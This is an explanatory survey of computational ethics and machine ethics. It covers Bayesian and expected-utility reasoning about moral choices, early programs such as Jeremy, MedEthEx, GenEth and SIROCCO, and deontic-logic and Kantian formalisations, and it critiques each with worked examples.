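# Computational ethics and Bayesian approaches to moral reasoning in machines

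## What has to be specified before a machine can apply a moral theory

Computational ethics studies moral theories and human moral judgement as algorithms, procedures that take a description of a situation and return a verdict or a choice. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives the field two aims, to build AI systems that behave acceptably and to understand how people reach moral decisions. Machine ethics aims more narrowly to design machines that make or constrain their own decisions on moral grounds, though *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) treats the two labels as names for one field. *Computational Approaches to Morality* (Bello and Malle, 2023) traces the work to the empirical study of moral behaviour and to philosophical ethics. Most of the programs come from the philosophical side and deal with moral decisions; far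 fewer model blame, and fewer still model moral emotions or sanctions. Bayesian methods, which represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, serve the field in several ways, and it is easy to mistake success in one for success in another.

Computational ethics draws on both normative and descriptive ethics, which study different things. Normative ethics studies what is right and wrong, while descriptive ethics studies what people believe is right and wrong and how they come to believe it. A German commission set up in 2016 to draft principles for self-driving cars prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save. Awad and colleagues report that research on public opinion, however, found people were typically willing to spare the young over the old. A programmer could write either policy in a few lines of code. But a programmer who fits a model to the survey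 answers has described what the public believes, and needs a further argument before calling the model's output right.

A program may need further instructions even when the normative question appears to be answered. Awad and colleagues give the example of kidney exchange, in which an algorithm matches donors to compatible patients. Several sets of matches may achieve the maximum number of transplants while giving kidneys to different people. Unless the programmer specifies how to choose among them, the order of rows in a database may determine who receives a kidney. The programmer could break the tie by ranking patients by general health, but poorer patients tend to have more illnesses, so this rule could rank them lower.

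The vision researcher David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, which help locate such a gap. The computational level is the problem to be solved, meaning which inputs go with which outputs. The algorithmic level is the series of steps that turns the inputs into the outputs, and the implementation level is the physical machinery, such as neurons or circuits, that carries them out. Different algorithms can solve the same problem, and each can run on different machines. The gap in the kidney case is at the computational level, so a better algorithm or a larger computer will not close it.

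It is less obvious where a moral theory belongs in this scheme, since an account of what is good is usually also a guide to how to act. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, considers treating a theory as an algorithm for the problem "do what is moral", but nobody knows how to specify that problem's inputs and outputs. A narrower proposal is to choose a particular dilemma, such as whether to kill one person to save five, and treat rival theories as rival algorithms for it. But the description of a dilemma already favours some theories. If it lists duties and omits outcomes, a duty-based theory can return an answer and an outcome-based theory cannot. Stenseke therefore defines each problem in the terms of a particular theory, so that "find the act with the best outcome" and "find an act that breaks no rule" are separate computational problems.

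This is a sensible choice for engineers, but it means that the machine succeeds only by the standard of the theory it applies. A machine might solve the utilitarian's problem perfectly, and a Kantian would still have no reason to approve of what it does.

The designer must specify the system's output as carefully as its input. Some of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues survey judge a given act, with a yes or no or on a scale from very ethical to very unethical, while others choose among several acts. The designer must also decide whether an act that falls short of the best is acceptable. If morality requires only what is permissible, a rough answer may be enough, but Stenseke argues that someone then has to state how rough it can be. If the best act has a value of 100 and the approximation finds one with a value of 50, the mathematics does not settle whether the second act is permissible.

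### Three families of theory as functions

Tolmeijer and colleagues introduce the three families of normative theory that dominate machine ethics with the case of a woman who helps an elderly man being harassed by teenagers on the subway. A consequentialist approves because her act spares the man pain and humiliation that outweigh the teenagers' amusement. A deontologist approves because people have a duty to help others in distress, and a virtue ethicist approves because the act displays benevolence and courage. A program would need quite different data to reach the same verdict by each theory.

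In its simplest form, consequentialism takes a set of possible acts *A* and a function *v* that assigns a number to the outcome of each act, and returns the act with the highest number:

a* = argmax v(a), over all a in A.

The hard part is defining *v*. The designer has to decide whose well-being counts, over what period, and how to measure it. If several things matter, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the designer also has to combine them, and simply adding their scores assumes that enough pleasure can make up for any amount of unfairness.

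More elaborate formulas contain more such assumptions, some of them easy to miss. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, define the true moral value of a course of action as

M = Σ γᵗ U(sₜ), summed over all future times t,

where U(sₜ) is the welfare in the state of the world at time *t* and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. They say that they argue for no particular ethical theory. Yet the formula ranks actions by their consequences alone, and it takes a side on some old disputes among consequentialists as well. A γ below 1 keeps an infinite sum finite, but it also makes later welfare count for less: at 0.99 a year, a harm a century from now has about 37 per cent of the weight of the same harm today. Their welfare function, moreover, has terms for individuals and for pairs in which one directly influences the other. Inequality between two people who never affect each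 other has no term of its own. One can defend both choices, but they are moral choices, and any formula precise enough to run will contain some like them.

A computational version of deontology takes a description of an act and a set of rules, and returns a verdict that the act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The difficulty lies in describing the act. Suppose John means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but, because he is misinformed, tells her the truth. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that, for a Kantian, John has acted wrongly despite the good result. A program that receives only his words and their effects cannot reach that verdict, which depends on his intention.

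Rules of the form "in situation X, do Y" appeal to programmers partly because they look like ordinary program code. Stenseke points out that they presuppose that the machine can tell when it is in situation X and that Y is the right response in every instance of X. "Do not harm others" translates fairly well into collision avoidance for a car, but it has no such short translation for a classroom robot, which might satisfy the rule best by never moving. Exceptions make the rules longer, and someone has to rank rules that conflict.

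The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", could be programmed as two different functions because it does not specify whose preferences to use as input. If the input is the agent's own preferences, a judge who would hate prison must not send anyone there. If the input is the preferences of everyone affected, the machine needs to know those preferences and needs a way to proceed when the convict's conflict with the public's.

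*Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, treats utilitarianism as a reward to maximise and deontology as a set of absolute boundaries. This difference is easy to lose in practice. A programmer who represents a prohibition as a penalty of 1,000 points has written a consequentialist program, because a gain of 1,001 points will outweigh the penalty.

Virtue ethics evaluates character, which is harder to write down than a rule or a score, so machine implementations usually rely on learning. A learning algorithm takes labelled examples, such as acts marked "courageous" or "not courageous", and returns a disposition, which is a function from new situations to verdicts or acts. The designer has to specify who labels the examples and which people count as models of virtue. Even then, the same examples can fit very different dispositions. If every courageous person in the training set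 is a soldier in uniform and everyone else is a civilian, a classifier that detects uniforms fits the data perfectly. Tolmeijer and colleagues also worry that no series of acts establishes a virtue without the reasons behind them. Stenseke acknowledges that learning is only one necessary part of virtue, and that one can recast the problems of the other two families of theories as learning problems too. The pairing of virtue ethics with machine learning is therefore a convenience with little philosophical significance.

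### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

The function *v* above presupposes that the machine knows what each act will lead to. Stenseke describes this as access to an oracle. Without an oracle, the standard substitute is expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* given act *a*, and u(o) is the outcome's value. Suppose a lifeboat crew can either rescue one swimmer for certain or try for a group of three, with a 0.4 chance of saving all three and a 0.6 chance of saving none. If utility is the number of lives saved, the expected utilities are 1 and 1.2, so the crew should try for the three. If the chance of saving the three is only 0.3, the expected utility of trying falls to 0.9 and the crew should rescue the one swimmer, although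 nobody's moral view has changed. Some people would prefer the certain rescue even at 0.4. To match that preference, the programmer must either value three lives at less than three times one life or abandon the formula.

The probabilities have to come from somewhere, and Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should alter them. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

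P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence in the hypothesis after the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an equivalent procedure that is easier to picture. The credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out drops to zero, and the remaining credences are scaled up by a common factor until they sum to 1.

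Suppose an observer wants to know whether a person counts everyone equally or favours friends, and initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The person can help either one friend or two strangers. Someone who counts everyone equally would help the friend with probability 0.1, perhaps by misjudging the situation, while someone who favours friends would do so with probability 0.7. The observer then sees the person help the friend on two separate occasions.

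| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of one such choice | Posterior after one | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everyone equally | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Favours friends | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.98 |

The first update multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.05 and 0.35. Dividing 0.35 by their sum, 0.40, gives a posterior of 0.875. The second update uses the posteriors as the new priors. The products are 0.875 × 0.7 = 0.6125 and 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.0125, which sum to 0.625, so the new posterior is 0.6125 / 0.625 = 0.98. Each choice multiplies the odds by seven, provided the two choices are independent once the person's values are fixed.

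The figure of 0.98 depends heavily on what the observer assumed. An observer who began at 0.05 for "favours friends" would reach only 0.27 after one choice and 0.72 after two. The list of hypotheses matters even more. Kanwal and colleagues argue that people who share the same values may still disagree, because a mind with limited resources must restrict how many of the affected parties it represents. This suggests a third hypothesis, that the person counts everyone equally but tends to overlook strangers, and would help the friend with probability 0.9. If the observer starts all three hypotheses at a third each, the same two choices put "favours friends" at 0.37 and the third hypothesis at 0.62. The observer now thinks the person is more likely to be overlooking strangers than favouring friends.

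Researchers build much richer versions of this inference. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that one can infer the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with calibrated uncertainty. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) adds norms, which are rules that members of a group treat as binding on one another, to the possible causes of behavior. A diner who carries a tray back may enjoy tidiness or may be following a norm, and observing other diners helps to distinguish the two. Both methods can assign probability only to explanations that their designers included.

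### Three roles for probability

A machine that advises the person in the example may need any of three probabilities. The first is the probability that help will reach the strangers in time, which is uncertainty about facts. The second is the probability that the person favours friends, which is inference about what people value. The third is the probability that favouring one's friends is morally justified, which is credence in a moral theory. The arithmetic is the same for all three, so it is tempting to carry confidence in one over to another.

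The evidence that could show a machine to be wrong depends on the kind of judgement it makes. Predictions about whether rescues will succeed can be checked against the outcomes, and if a forecaster's 70 per cent predictions come true about 70 per cent of the time, the forecasts are well calibrated. A model of someone's values can be tested by whether it predicts that person's next choice. No comparable event can show whether partiality is justified. Tolmeijer and colleagues contrast moral machines with thermostats, whose performance can be measured against objective standards. There is no agreement on whether universal moral values exist that could provide such a standard for moral machines.

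An observer who sees a person help a friend can use Bayes' rule to update the hypothesis "this person favours friends". Using the same evidence to update "it is right to favour friends" requires the probability of that behaviour if partiality is right, and its probability if partiality is wrong. If people would help their friends just as often either way, the two likelihoods are equal and the posterior is the same as the prior, however many choices the observer records. The evidence can change the posterior only if one assumes that what people do or think tends to correspond to what is right. That assumption may be reasonable in some cases, but the success of the behavioural model is not evidence for it.

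The dispute over self-driving cars has the same structure. A perfect estimate of how much weight the public gives to age would not change the German commission's position, since the commission never denied that people have such preferences. Kanwal and colleagues go further and warn that a machine trained to imitate human judgements may reproduce the limits of human reasoning along with human values. The other roles also contribute little to one another. Accurate forecasts of who will survive a crash do not show how people weigh the young against the old, and certainty that utilitarianism is true would not tell the lifeboat's crew their chance of reaching the three swimmers.

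The evidence about moral theories, if there is any, is presumably considered judgement about cases. Awad and colleagues propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium, in which researchers adjust formal principles and measured intuitions until they cohere. A Bayesian version would still need priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long disagreement between subjective Bayesians, who permit any prior that obeys the probability rules, and objective Bayesians, who want credence spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise. The priors that an even spread produces depend on how the theories are divided. If the options are consequentialism and deontology, each gets 0.5. If consequentialism is split into a version that assesses single acts and a version that assesses rules, consequentialism as a whole gets two thirds. In the example of the friend and the strangers,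 a badly chosen prior did limited damage because every further choice multiplied the odds by seven. With moral theories the likelihoods may be nearly equal, in which case the posterior depends mostly on the prior.

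## Early programs that scored actions and learned from cases, 1982 to 2014

In *Ethical machines*, the statistician I. J. Good (1986) imagined a machine that would study how people behave and what they write about morality, infer a consistent set of principles and deduce their practical consequences. The paper first appeared in 1982, in the tenth volume of the series *Machine Intelligence*; the later date comes from a listing of a 1986 printing with the same page numbers. Good considered Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics a reasonable start, but of no help with quantitative problems such as dividing scarce resources. For these, he suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine might settle on maximising expected utility, using Bayesian probabilities. He did not think philosophers would have to solve all their problems first.

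Good's two kinds of evidence can conflict. Many people write that a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's but give mostly to their neighbours. A machine would have to treat either the writing or the giving as a mistake, and the evidence alone does not show which is wrong.

Good also saw that a utilitarian machine would have to compare utility between people. The usual way to measure a person's utilities is to observe their choices among gambles. If Ann is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of coffee or water, tea lies halfway between the other two on her scale. Her choices fix the spacing of the scale but not its unit, because she would make the same choices if all her utilities were multiplied by ten. But multiplying them can change which policy has the highest total utility. If one policy gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Bob 2, the second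 has the higher total. If Ann's utilities are multiplied by ten, the first wins by 10 to 2. No record of what Ann and Bob choose for themselves, however long, shows which unit is right. A designer could set everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, but then Ann's choice of drink would count as much as whether Bob lives or dies.

Good raised two further problems, how to weight future generations and how to value other organisms. The unborn make no choices that a machine could observe, and a discount factor like the one in the previous section simply assigns them a weight. Tiny differences in the weight given to each animal matter a great deal. If a hen counts for a thousandth of a person, a farm of 100,000 hens counts for as much as 100 people, but if a hen counts for a millionth, the farm counts for a tenth of one person.

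### Jeremy: adding up pleasure

Two decades later, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson worked with Chris Armen on Jeremy, a program that leaves such comparisons to its user. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the program, which applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's founders, called the procedure "moral arithmetic". The developers' website, Machine Ethics, dates the program to 2004.

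For each act and each person affected, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, which the program codes from 2 to −2, and one of three levels of likelihood, which it codes as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers and adds the products. A fuller version of the calculation includes duration:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected.

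Suppose a woman can spend Saturday either visiting her uncle in hospital or taking two children to a fair. The visit would cheer the uncle for three days, and every other effect would last one day.

| Person | Visit the uncle | Go to the fair |
|---|---|---|
| Uncle | 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 | −1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Older child | −1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Younger child | −1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
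| Total | 3.5 | 2.7 |

She should visit the uncle. But the 2006 version of Jeremy has no entry for duration, and without it the fair scores higher, 2.7 to 0.3. Both versions treat the uncle's 2 and a child's 2 as the same amount of pleasure only because the user picked the same level for both.

The scale is also too short, because its lowest score is −2 whether a person has a toothache or is dying in agony. If a gang torments a man, he contributes −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, and three mildly amused onlookers contribute 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4. The total is 0.8, while leaving him alone scores zero, so the 2006 version recommends the torment.

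Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same data, since it adds correctly, is impartial and can consider every option. They abandoned the theory because they wanted one that agreed with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Hedonistic act utilitarianism can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, and scoring pleasure on a finer scale would not remove that objection.

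### MedEthEx: learning which duty prevails

Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Each is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, but Anderson and colleagues object that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing. They proposed instead to find cases on which ethicists agree and have a program learn a general rule from the verdicts.

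The program MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both acts on nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. The developers left out justice, the fourth principle in the medical ethics framework they used, so a shortage of the treatment could not affect the verdict.

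In one training case a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and he will probably die without it.

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Difference in favour of accepting | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The total score favours trying again by 5 points, but the ethicists' verdict is to accept the patient's decision, because it is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. In another training case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer. The verdict in this case is to try again, and the score differences (trying again minus accepting) are +2, +2 and −2.

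No positive weights on the three duties can produce both verdicts. If the weights are *n*, *b* and *a*, the first verdict requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*) and the second requires *n* + *b* > *a*. But the second inequality makes 3*a* less than 3(*n* + *b*), and therefore less than 4(*n* + *b*), which contradicts the first. Because weighted sums failed, the developers turned to learning logical rules instead.

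Adding up the weighted duties fails partly because of the scale they chose, though. Accepting a refusal scores +1 for autonomy if the decision is less than fully autonomous and +2 if it is fully autonomous. If they had used 10 instead of 2, weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.9 would have given the ethicists' verdict in both cases, and in every other case of this dilemma.

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. The developers supplied four cases with their verdicts and made four negative examples by swapping the two acts. The resulting rule is to try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence.

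The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of preventable harm, three levels of lost benefit and two states of autonomy. The rule matched what the developers took to be the ethicists' consensus in all 14 cases outside the training set. However, 12 of those 14 verdicts follow from the training cases by simple comparison, which makes the result less impressive. For example, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to death, the doctor should also accept one that will do the patient less harm.

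In the two remaining cases, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and treatment would prevent harm but not improve the patient's quality of life. MedEthEx returned "try again" for both because its search favours rules that restrict as few duties as possible. A rule that gave harm and lost benefit equal weight would also fit the four training cases, but it would accept the refusal in the milder of these two. Anderson and colleagues present their result as support for Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to help, but within this dilemma the support depends on the verdict in that one case.

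The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, a program that reminds patients to take their medication. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The duty scores change as the hours pass, and EthEl contacts an overseer when the rule favours doing so. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues describe a later medical advisor, developed at the Technical University of Munich, that covers a wider range of hospital dilemmas.

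### GenEth: learning the duties as well

The developers of MedEthEx chose its duties before they trained it. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) set out to have a program learn the duties too, through a dialogue with ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a general tool for this. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible acts, names the relevant features, rates how much of each feature each act has and says which act is preferable. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if the preferable act has more of it than the other act, and a duty to minimise it if the preferable act has less. When two cases have identical ratings but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases or rate the existing features more finely.

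One GenEth example concerns whether an automated system should take control of a car from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the right act is to leave the driver in control. Taking control and leaving the driver in control are equal on preventing a collision and on staying in lane, but leaving the driver in control is better by 2 on autonomy, so GenEth stores the case as (0, 0, 2). Swapping the acts gives a negative example, (0, 0, −2).

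The program starts with a minimum of −2 on every duty, a principle so permissive that each act counts as preferable to the other. It then raises the minimums until the negative example fails and the positive one still passes. Here a minimum of −1 on autonomy is enough. In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane on an empty road and the system should take over, which gives duty differences of (0, 2, −2). The autonomy minimum would exclude this correct verdict, so the program adds an alternative clause. An act is now preferable if it is better by at least 1 on staying in lane, or if its differences on staying in lane and autonomy are both at least −1.

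Six driving cases produced a principle with five such clauses. One of them ranks an act higher if it is better by at least 1 on staying in lane, whatever its other effects. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. This clause ranks steering the car back into its lane above leaving the driver in control, even though steering back would hit the pedestrian. Another clause, on preventing harm, ranks leaving the driver in control higher, so the principle ranks each act above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a handful of cases cannot cover everything a car might encounter. GenEth would revise the minimums if an ethicist entered the pedestrian case, but someone would first have to think of it.

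To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's, and on every question a majority agreed with the program. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person's answers, 95 of 112 matched, or about 85 per cent.

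About 60 per cent of the questions came from the cases used in training. GenEth had to return the verdicts it was given for those cases, so a match shows only that other ethicists share the trainer's opinion, not how well the principle extends to new cases. The overall agreement figure combines both kinds of question. Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would improve agreement. It probably would, but it would also do part of the ethicists' work, since noticing what matters in a situation is a large part of judging it. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma for which MedEthEx had assumed a consensus.

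### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO: comparing cases

Two programs by Bruce McLaren use case-based reasoning, which approaches a new problem through its resemblance to old ones, without trying to extract a general principle. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (McLaren, 2006), which describes the programs, argues that ethical principles are too abstract to apply by formal deduction and that philosophers do not agree on which theory is best.

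Truth-Teller compares two cases in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth. It lists the reasons that apply to both, those that apply more strongly in one, and those that apply in only one, and the user decides what follows from them. Given a doctor and a business partner who are each tempted to hide bad news, it might report that both owe the other person the truth, but only the doctor has reason to fear that the news will damage someone's health. SIROCCO works in engineering ethics. Given a description of a new dilemma, it retrieves past cases and principles from professional codes that are likely to be relevant, so that a person can build an argument from them. It retrieved relevant material successfully, though not as well as an ethics review board given the same task.

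This division of labour avoids the driving principle's contradiction because neither program issues a verdict, but it also makes them unsuitable for a machine that has to act without a person to consult. The Andersons think McLaren gave up on general principles too early, since a problem that is ill-defined for ethics as a whole may have a definite answer in a narrow domain. GenEth can also explain why it favoured an act by showing the relevant clause of its learned principle and the training case behind that clause.

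### Ethicists as the standard of correctness

That explanation is only as good as the verdicts behind it. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that moral intuitions respond to irrelevant details of a situation and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect because, as they say in a note, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test ethicists' intuitions about cases. The Andersons maintain that long and careful thought about ethics does produce expertise.

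Hooker and Kim also argue that the scoring cannot protect autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand people by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. They say the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh a benefit of 10,000, but −2 if only one person benefited. This would be a serious problem for a program that adds up scores, as Jeremy does, but MedEthEx does not add them up. Its rule is to accept a fully autonomous refusal however much harm follows, and a similar clause could protect the manager however many people benefited. The program would learn such a clause only if the ethicists' verdicts required it.

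Their third objection is that the method does not help where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not make decisions in such cases. They expect few of them, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Where disagreement remains, GenEth can at least show whether it concerns which features are relevant, to what degree they are present or how much weight they carry. Anderson and Anderson also suggest attaching a probability to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind the training verdicts. But a four-to-one majority among ethicists justifies a credence of 0.8 in the verdict only if there is reason to think that ethicists are right about 80% of the time.

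The advice to abstain suits MedEthEx, which can leave a hard case to the doctor, but not a car that is about to hit someone. The car has no time to return the decision to a person, and doing nothing also has consequences. Instead of using expert verdicts, Hooker and Kim would derive a machine's rules from the requirement, stated in formal logic, that an agent's reasons be consistent.

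## Duties and prohibitions in formal logic, 2005 to 2025

Hooker and Kim hold that people act for reasons, so every action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which is also the form of a machine instruction. A machine can learn what people prefer by watching them, but as Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out, this doesn't show which principles are defensible. That takes an argument, and formal logic lets anyone check an argument step by step.

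Deontic logic adds a symbol for "ought" to ordinary logic, so that O p means that p is obligatory. An act is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, written O ¬p, and permitted if it is not forbidden. In the standard system, O p is true if p holds in every ideal world, which is a possible situation in which everybody does everything they should. It follows that if p is obligatory, and it ought to be that q holds whenever p does, then q is obligatory too. The system also assumes that there is at least one ideal world, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

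Suppose a care robot has a camera, and its program contains one fact and two rules:

- The patient objects to the camera: r.
- If the patient objects, the camera must be off: r → O c.
- It ought to be that, if the camera is off, a nurse visits every hour: O(c → n).

The fact and the rule about objections imply O c, so the camera is off in every ideal world. Every ideal world also satisfies the rule about visits, so a nurse visits every hour in all of them, which gives O n. A manager who dislikes the cost of the visits can see which two rules to dispute.

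In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe an early project that chose among candidate moral rules by searching for a proof that the expected outcome followed from them.

### Duties that arise from a broken duty

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle that the standard system cannot handle. It consists of four sentences:

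- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O g.
- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O ¬t.
- He does not go: ¬g.

Jones's duty to go and the rule about telling the neighbours together imply that he ought to tell them (O t), by the same steps as in the robot example. The fact that he stays at home and the rule about silence imply that he ought not to tell them (O ¬t). The system rules out having both duties, yet the English sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others.

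Translating the rules differently does not help. If the rule about silence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it adds nothing, because Jones goes in every ideal world, so any statement about what happens there if he stays at home is true by default. It would be just as true that he ought to burn down the neighbours' house if he stays at home. If the rule about telling the neighbours becomes g → O t, it is also true by default, because he does not actually go.

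The obligation operator O refers only to worlds in which nobody has done anything wrong. This is a serious omission for a machine, since duties to apologize, compensate people and make emergency stops arise because something has gone wrong.

Later systems make obligation relative to a context. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses one by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. In this system, O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. Roughly, A must hold in the best worlds where B is true, even if those worlds are far from ideal. O{t|g} and O{¬t|¬g} do not conflict, because the first applies when g is true and the second when g is false.

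Jones still needs to know what to do now, and if he can infer a duty to call from his duty to go, and a duty to stay silent from the fact that he is not going, the contradiction returns. The logic of Carmo and Jones avoids this by separating what an agent can still do from what the agent could have done earlier. Once it is settled that Jones will not go, his actual duty is to stay silent, while the duty to go remains as an ideal that he has violated. But someone has to tell the machine when the matter is settled. If Jones still has an hour to spare, deciding to ignore his duty to go should not cancel it.

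### Kant's test as a proof

Deontic logic shows what follows from a set of duties, but not where the duties come from. One source is Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law, a test of whether an agent could will that everyone act on the agent's maxim. A maxim is a principle that states what the agent will do and for what purpose.

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways to mechanise Kant's test of maxims. A machine could deduce verdicts from facts and check them for consistency, use a nonmonotonic logic (in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion), or treat deliberation as revising a set of beliefs. He had already warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that a consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. Saptawijaya and Pereira later wrote that they knew of no program that implemented his proposals.

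Singh gives an example that supports the warning, in which a mother kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Every mother could do the same without logical contradiction, because killing, unlike promising, does not depend on a social practice that would collapse. Singh therefore follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. The mother's maxim fails this test because, if all mothers acted on it, she might not have survived her own infancy.

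Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, adopts the same interpretation and works through the test in three steps:

1. State the maxim. Karli will make Jan a false promise to repay a loan, in order to get money to travel.
2. Universalise it. Everyone who wants money to travel makes someone a false promise to repay.
3. Check whether Karli can will both her maxim and its universal version without contradiction.

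Universalising the maxim mechanically replaces Karli with "everyone" and Jan, who appears in the act but not in its purpose, with "someone". The check requires three background facts: somebody else also wants money to travel, a promise to repay brings in money only if the listener believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. In the universalised world somebody makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises and Karli's promise will not get her the money. But to act on her maxim, she must believe that her promise is a means of getting it. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is forbidden.

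The assumption about when people believe promises is too strong. Karli's own false promise already implies that nobody will believe her, whatever anyone else does. The contradiction therefore appears without the universal law, which was supposed to be central to the test. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies and that the logic would need quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to express this. The universal law would then matter again, but so would the number of people who share Karli's purpose. If she wanted the money for something that hardly anyone else wants, her false promise would pass the test.

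Olson's proof against murder has a similar weakness. Karli plans to murder Jan, the rival candidate for a job. The proof assumes that Karli can hold the job securely only if nobody murders her, and that somebody else wants to be hired over her. Without the second assumption, there is no contradiction and the test permits the murder. Olson replies that Karli can never be certain that she has no other rivals. Even so, the proof depends on the danger to Karli, not on Jan's death.

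A third proof starts from Karli's maxim of helping nobody in order to have leisure time. It derives a duty to help others, since Karli would not be alive to want anything if nobody ever helped anybody. The logic defines an obligation by reversing the act and keeping the purpose, so the proof concludes that Karli must help someone in order to have leisure time, a motive that a Kantian would find inadequate.

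Singh's version runs in Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs and checks every step. Her version assumes that nobody believes a statement if everybody says it falsely. From this, Isabelle proves that lying is forbidden, because a lie works only if someone believes it, and that joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who do not believe it. Singh's system passes all eight of her tests of fidelity to Kantian ethics, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two. But Singh wrote the tests and checked the system against them while building it, so the perfect score shows mainly that the system matches her reading of Kant.

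### Maxims that are too narrow or too broad

Singh includes the agent's circumstances in the maxim, which lets the test distinguish between situations but also allows overly narrow maxims to pass. Suppose a man's maxim is to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. If everyone adopted it, only the few people called John Doe would lie, trust would survive and the lies would still work, so the maxim passes.

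A maxim that is too broad can fail Kant's test when it should pass. Some critics of Kant object that a man who marries a man fails the test if his maxim is that men should marry the men they want to spend their lives with, because human reproduction would stop if all men married men. Kantians reply that his maxim is really to marry the person he loves, who happens to be a man. Everyone can adopt that maxim. Both maxims apply to the same marriage, and choosing between them requires knowing why people marry.

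A bad maxim can also pass the test if it describes the act too broadly. Olson points out that Karli's murder of Jan can be truthfully described as destroying a collection of cells, which the test may permit. To stop people from tailoring their maxims, Olson leaves out circumstances altogether. Yet he says the test would permit a surgeon to cut a willing patient, and the description must then include a circumstance, the patient's willingness.

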